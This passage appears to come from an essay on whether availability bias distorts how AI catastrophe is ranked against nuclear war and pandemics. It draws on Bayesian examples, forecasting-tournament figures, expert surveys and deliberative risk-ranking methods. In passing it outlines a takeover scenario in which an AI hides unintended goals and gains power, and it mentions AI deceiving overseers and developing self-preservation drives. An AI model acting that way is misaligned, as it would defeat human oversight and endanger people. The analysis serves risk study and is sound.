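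A debunking argument can still change the estimate of someone who relied on other people's opinions. Suppose a woman has her own reasons to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Her neighbors are frightened of AI, and she thinks they would be four times as likely to be frightened if the danger were real than if it were not. That raises her odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If she then learns that they got their fear from films and would have been just as afraid of a harmless technology, she should return to 5%. She has no reason to go lower, because their fear is not evidence either way.

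A real bias can also leave the order of the hazards correct. If someone puts nuclear war at 5% and AI at 1%, and vivid images have doubled the figure for nuclear war, the corrected figure is 2.5% and nuclear war still comes first. The order would reverse only if the images had inflated the figure more than fivefold, and most experiments on vividness have found small effects.

So both arguments need an estimate of the risk that doesn't depend on what people can picture. Lichtenstein and colleagues had government counts of tornado deaths, so they could say that students overestimated them. Nobody has a count of AI catastrophes to compare with the public's fears.

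*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing AI with a method engineers use for reactors. Engineers list the ways a reactor could fail, break each failure into steps and combine the probabilities of the steps. The paper criticizes current AI assessments for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. Writing down every step would at least let critics see which one they dispute.

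But engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems deceiving the people who oversee them. Experts would have to supply many of the numbers from judgment, and they might leave out whatever didn't come to mind. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. They removed three major causes, including ignition faults, from some people's lists. Judging by the answers of people who saw the full list, those with the shorter list should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

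### What a past event proves

The concreteness objection is better than either debunking argument because it is about the hazards rather than anyone's psychology. For an atomic bomb to destroy a city, uranium had to sustain a chain reaction, engineers had to build a working weapon, an aircraft had to deliver it, and a government had to be willing to use it. People could reasonably doubt all of this in 1940, but the destruction of Hiroshima showed that every step was possible.

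An AI catastrophe also depends on several steps, but people still have to argue for most of them. In one common account, an AI system acquires goals nobody intended, hides them, gains enough power to do great harm and can't be stopped in time. Someone who gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the whole sequence at 0.6^4, or about 13%. They could find every step more likely than not and still think this catastrophe probably won't happen. Other routes would add to the total, but they would have to argue for those too.

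It is reasonable to raise the estimate for a hazard because it has struck before, but a mistake to raise it further because the event is memorable.

Suppose engineers build a dam to a new design that is either dangerous, with a 10% chance of a deadly failure in any decade, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. An inspector thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the design is dangerous. In its first decade, the dam fails and drowns part of a town.

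By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by how much more likely the failure was if the design is dangerous than if it isn't. That ratio is 10% divided by 1%, or 10, so her odds become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. If the town rebuilds the dam to the same design, the chance that it fails in the next decade is about 7.4% (0.71 × 10% + 0.29 × 1%).

That evening, she watches footage of the flood. The flood would have looked just as terrible if a fairly safe dam had failed by bad luck, so the ratio for the footage is 1 and her odds should stay the same, even though the footage feels like further proof. If she multiplies by 10 again, she counts the failure twice.

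| What she counts | Chance that the design is dangerous | Chance of failure in the next decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 2.8% |
| The failure | 71% | 7.4% |
| The failure, then the footage as if it were a second failure | 96% | 9.7% |

Footage can be evidence if it shows something new, such as a crack that only the dangerous design would develop. Otherwise, how often she sees it should make no difference.

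Suppose she also has to rank a chemical plant that has never had an accident, and its engineers have good grounds for an estimate of 8.5%. The plant should rank first, but counting the dam's failure twice would put the dam first. If the estimate for the plant were 3%, the dam would rank first either way, so double counting changes the order only when the estimates for two hazards are fairly close.

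If she tries to correct for the bias caused by the flood by ignoring the failure completely, she goes back to 2.8%, which is about twice as far from the correct figure as 9.7% is. People who rank AI above nuclear war because "Hiroshima is just vivid" risk the same mistake. They should count Hiroshima once, however many pictures of mushroom clouds they have seen. They should also count the break-in at Hugging Face once, as evidence that AI agents can attack a company without instructions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could kill millions of people.

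The lack of any AI catastrophe so far is also evidence, but weak evidence, because capable AI is so new. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 10%, there would be a 66% chance of four years without one. If it were 1%, the chance would be 96%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favor the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1. No one has attacked a city with a nuclear weapon for 81 years, and the same calculation favors an annual risk of 1% over 10% by more than 2,000 to 1. Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons and even more so for AI.

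### Mass death and extinction

Hiroshima and COVID-19 showed that nuclear weapons and diseases can cause mass death, but neither came close to causing extinction. Nor did the 1918 influenza, which killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of humanity.

Any claim that a hazard could cause human extinction has to rely on argument. The case that a nuclear war could kill everyone depends on models of smoke, sunlight and harvests, and on guesses about how the last survivors would fare. Hiroshima is evidence that nuclear bombs can destroy cities, but not for the later steps in that case.

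This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone if it does, while an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. The nuclear catastrophe is ten times as likely, but extinction from AI is five times as likely as extinction from nuclear catastrophe (0.1% against 0.02%).

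A long record can even show that a hazard is survivable. Our species has lived with natural diseases for at least 200,000 years. If they had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning works, because nobody would be here to ask if the species had died out. But our survival through so many natural pandemics suggests that they are a small extinction risk. The same reasoning doesn't apply to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or AI, because they are too recent.

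The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks separated the two outcomes. It included specialists in each hazard and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events months or years ahead. The table shows their median estimates of what would happen by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists in that hazard |
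| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. They could therefore accept the concreteness objection for catastrophe without accepting it for extinction.

Eisikovits was responding to a statement about extinction, and the death tolls he compared have little bearing on that. His comparison is much more relevant to a government that wants to prevent any disaster that could kill millions of people. Such a government has good reason to start with the hazards that have already killed millions, unless someone can show that an AI disaster is probable enough to make up for the lack of a precedent.

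### Do experts escape the bias?

In the Oregon group's study of 30 activities and technologies, experts' risk ratings closely followed expected annual deaths, while the public's depended heavily on dread. The experts seem to have avoided relying on availability by using statistics, but nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes. Slovic warned in 1987 that experts show many of the public's biases when they have to go beyond the data and rely on intuition.

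Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Finally, each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that governments and companies do nothing new about AI.

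| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chosen as a top concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not in the top five |

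The experts' top risks by severity and by concern overlap, but the concern list has deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality in place of competition and false information. Overreliance on AI differed more, ranking 20th by severity and eighth by concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may have raised the experts' concern about some risks outside their own fields, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale missed.

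Salience is a plausible explanation for how overreliance ranks, since almost every expert must have seen someone trust a chatbot too much. But different people produced the two lists. Between 34 and 163 specialists rated the severity of each risk, while all the experts could choose any risk as a concern. A list of top concerns from the specialists alone would make a better comparison.

Availability can affect severity ratings too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change. If so, experts would tend to rate weapons above inequality for much the same reason that the public might rank nuclear war above AI.

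In the experts' estimates, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm to something like democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count. An expert with no idea of the answer who spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest figures in the table. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people, including experts in decision analysis, lean toward equal shares when they divide probability among categories. The use of five levels could therefore have raised some of the experts' estimates for catastrophe.

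### People who think about one danger all day

Someone who studies engineered viruses can easily think of many ways a pandemic could start. If availability affects experts, we should expect them to overrate the hazard they work on. Saeri and colleagues raise this possibility about their own panel, because they asked panelists to rate only the risks they knew best.

The 2022 tournament fits this prediction. AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters'. But if both groups of specialists exaggerate by about the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, and AI remains the greater extinction risk. The gaps differed more for catastrophe. Nuclear specialists' estimate was twice the superforecasters', while AI specialists' was more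 than five times as high, which was enough to put AI first in the specialists' ranking.

There are other explanations for these gaps. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, just as people who fear AI may choose to watch films about it. Specialists may also be right, because they know more. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on at least one question about AI. They gave it about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

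To separate these explanations, researchers could question people about a hazard when they start working on it and again a year or two later. If people chose the work because they already feared the hazard, their first answers would show it. A later rise in concern would have to come from knowledge or availability, which are hard to distinguish because studying a danger increases both.

Field's survey of AI experts also found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew less about the theory of AI safety were more likely to be in the first group. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off AI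 that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it fairly well.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This is another debunking argument, and it has the same weakness. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't make astrology true. Some experts may also have read more about safety because they were already worried. The relationship was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

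The survey also tested the effect of vividness. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts, including a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved only slightly toward concern, and he found no significant difference between the texts. If vivid stories easily swayed experts, Aschenbrenner's should have shifted opinions more than the others. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

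### Giving every hazard the same four pages

Experts and the public might rank hazards better if they compared them using the same kinds of information about each one. After the EPA's experience in the 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to do this, which Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. Risk experts decide which hazards to compare and which of their qualities matter, then summarize each hazard in a standard format. Members of the public or other groups use the summaries to rank the hazards.

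In a typical session, participants first read the summaries, about four pages each, and rank the hazards on their own. They then say how much they care about each quality, such as average deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event or whether people can control their exposure. A calculation turns those answers into a second ranking, and participants consider why it differs from the one they made by intuition. They then discuss the hazards and agree on a group ranking. At the end, each person makes a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

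The method should weaken the effect of availability because a hazard with no famous photographs gets as much space as one with many. Dread can still affect the ranking, since participants can decide that lack of control matters to them. The method tries to keep them from mistaking dread or a vivid memory for a belief about the number of deaths.

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at an imaginary middle school. The intuitive and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent, and participants were satisfied with the results. Different people and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks, which the researchers described as high-variance. *Evaluating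 an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports similar results from Chinese participants.

Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because everyone has read the same summaries and could share the same errors. Some later studies looked for bias more directly. In 2012, 26 people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica used the method to rank ten threats to the United States. Hurricane Sandy struck after the first of the three workshops, but people in the later two didn't rank hurricanes significantly higher. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares a deliberative ranking of such threats with a nationally representative survey and concludes that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

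The people in those workshops agreed least about a nuclear attack by terrorists, which has never happened. The three groups ranked it first, third and sixth out of ten. Some participants argued that only a government had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others argued that weapons always spread eventually. After hours of discussion and a careful summary, they still disagreed about how much weight to give the lack of a precedent, which is also the main disagreement about AI.

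Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, planned an experiment that would suit this problem well. Some participants would see only numbers for "Risk A" and "Risk B", while others would see the risks' names and descriptions. If people ranked nuclear war much higher when they knew its name, the name must have added something that the numbers left out. It might be an image of a mushroom cloud, or a reasonable moral objection to killing people on purpose. The report also recommends telling officials where participants disagreed, as well as the final ranking.

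*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, which describes work at the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that an ordinal ranking alone doesn't show how much greater one risk is than another. The first-ranked hazard could be slightly worse than the second or a thousand times worse.

Nobody seems to have published a deliberative ranking of this kind that compares AI with nuclear war and pandemics. In the nearest exercise with the public, which was simpler, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about making AI safe (Citizens Foundation, 2023). The participants added 44 of the 136 statements, including all of the top five, so an official list would have missed what people cared about most. But they compared concerns about AI only with one another, as the experts in the Delphi study did.

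A deliberative ranking that included AI would need a summary giving its average deaths per year. For a population of 8 billion, and counting only extinction, the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about 390,000 deaths a year between 2022 and 2100, and the AI specialists' 3% comes to about 3.1 million. Whoever wrote the summary would have to choose one figure or print both before the participants ranked anything.
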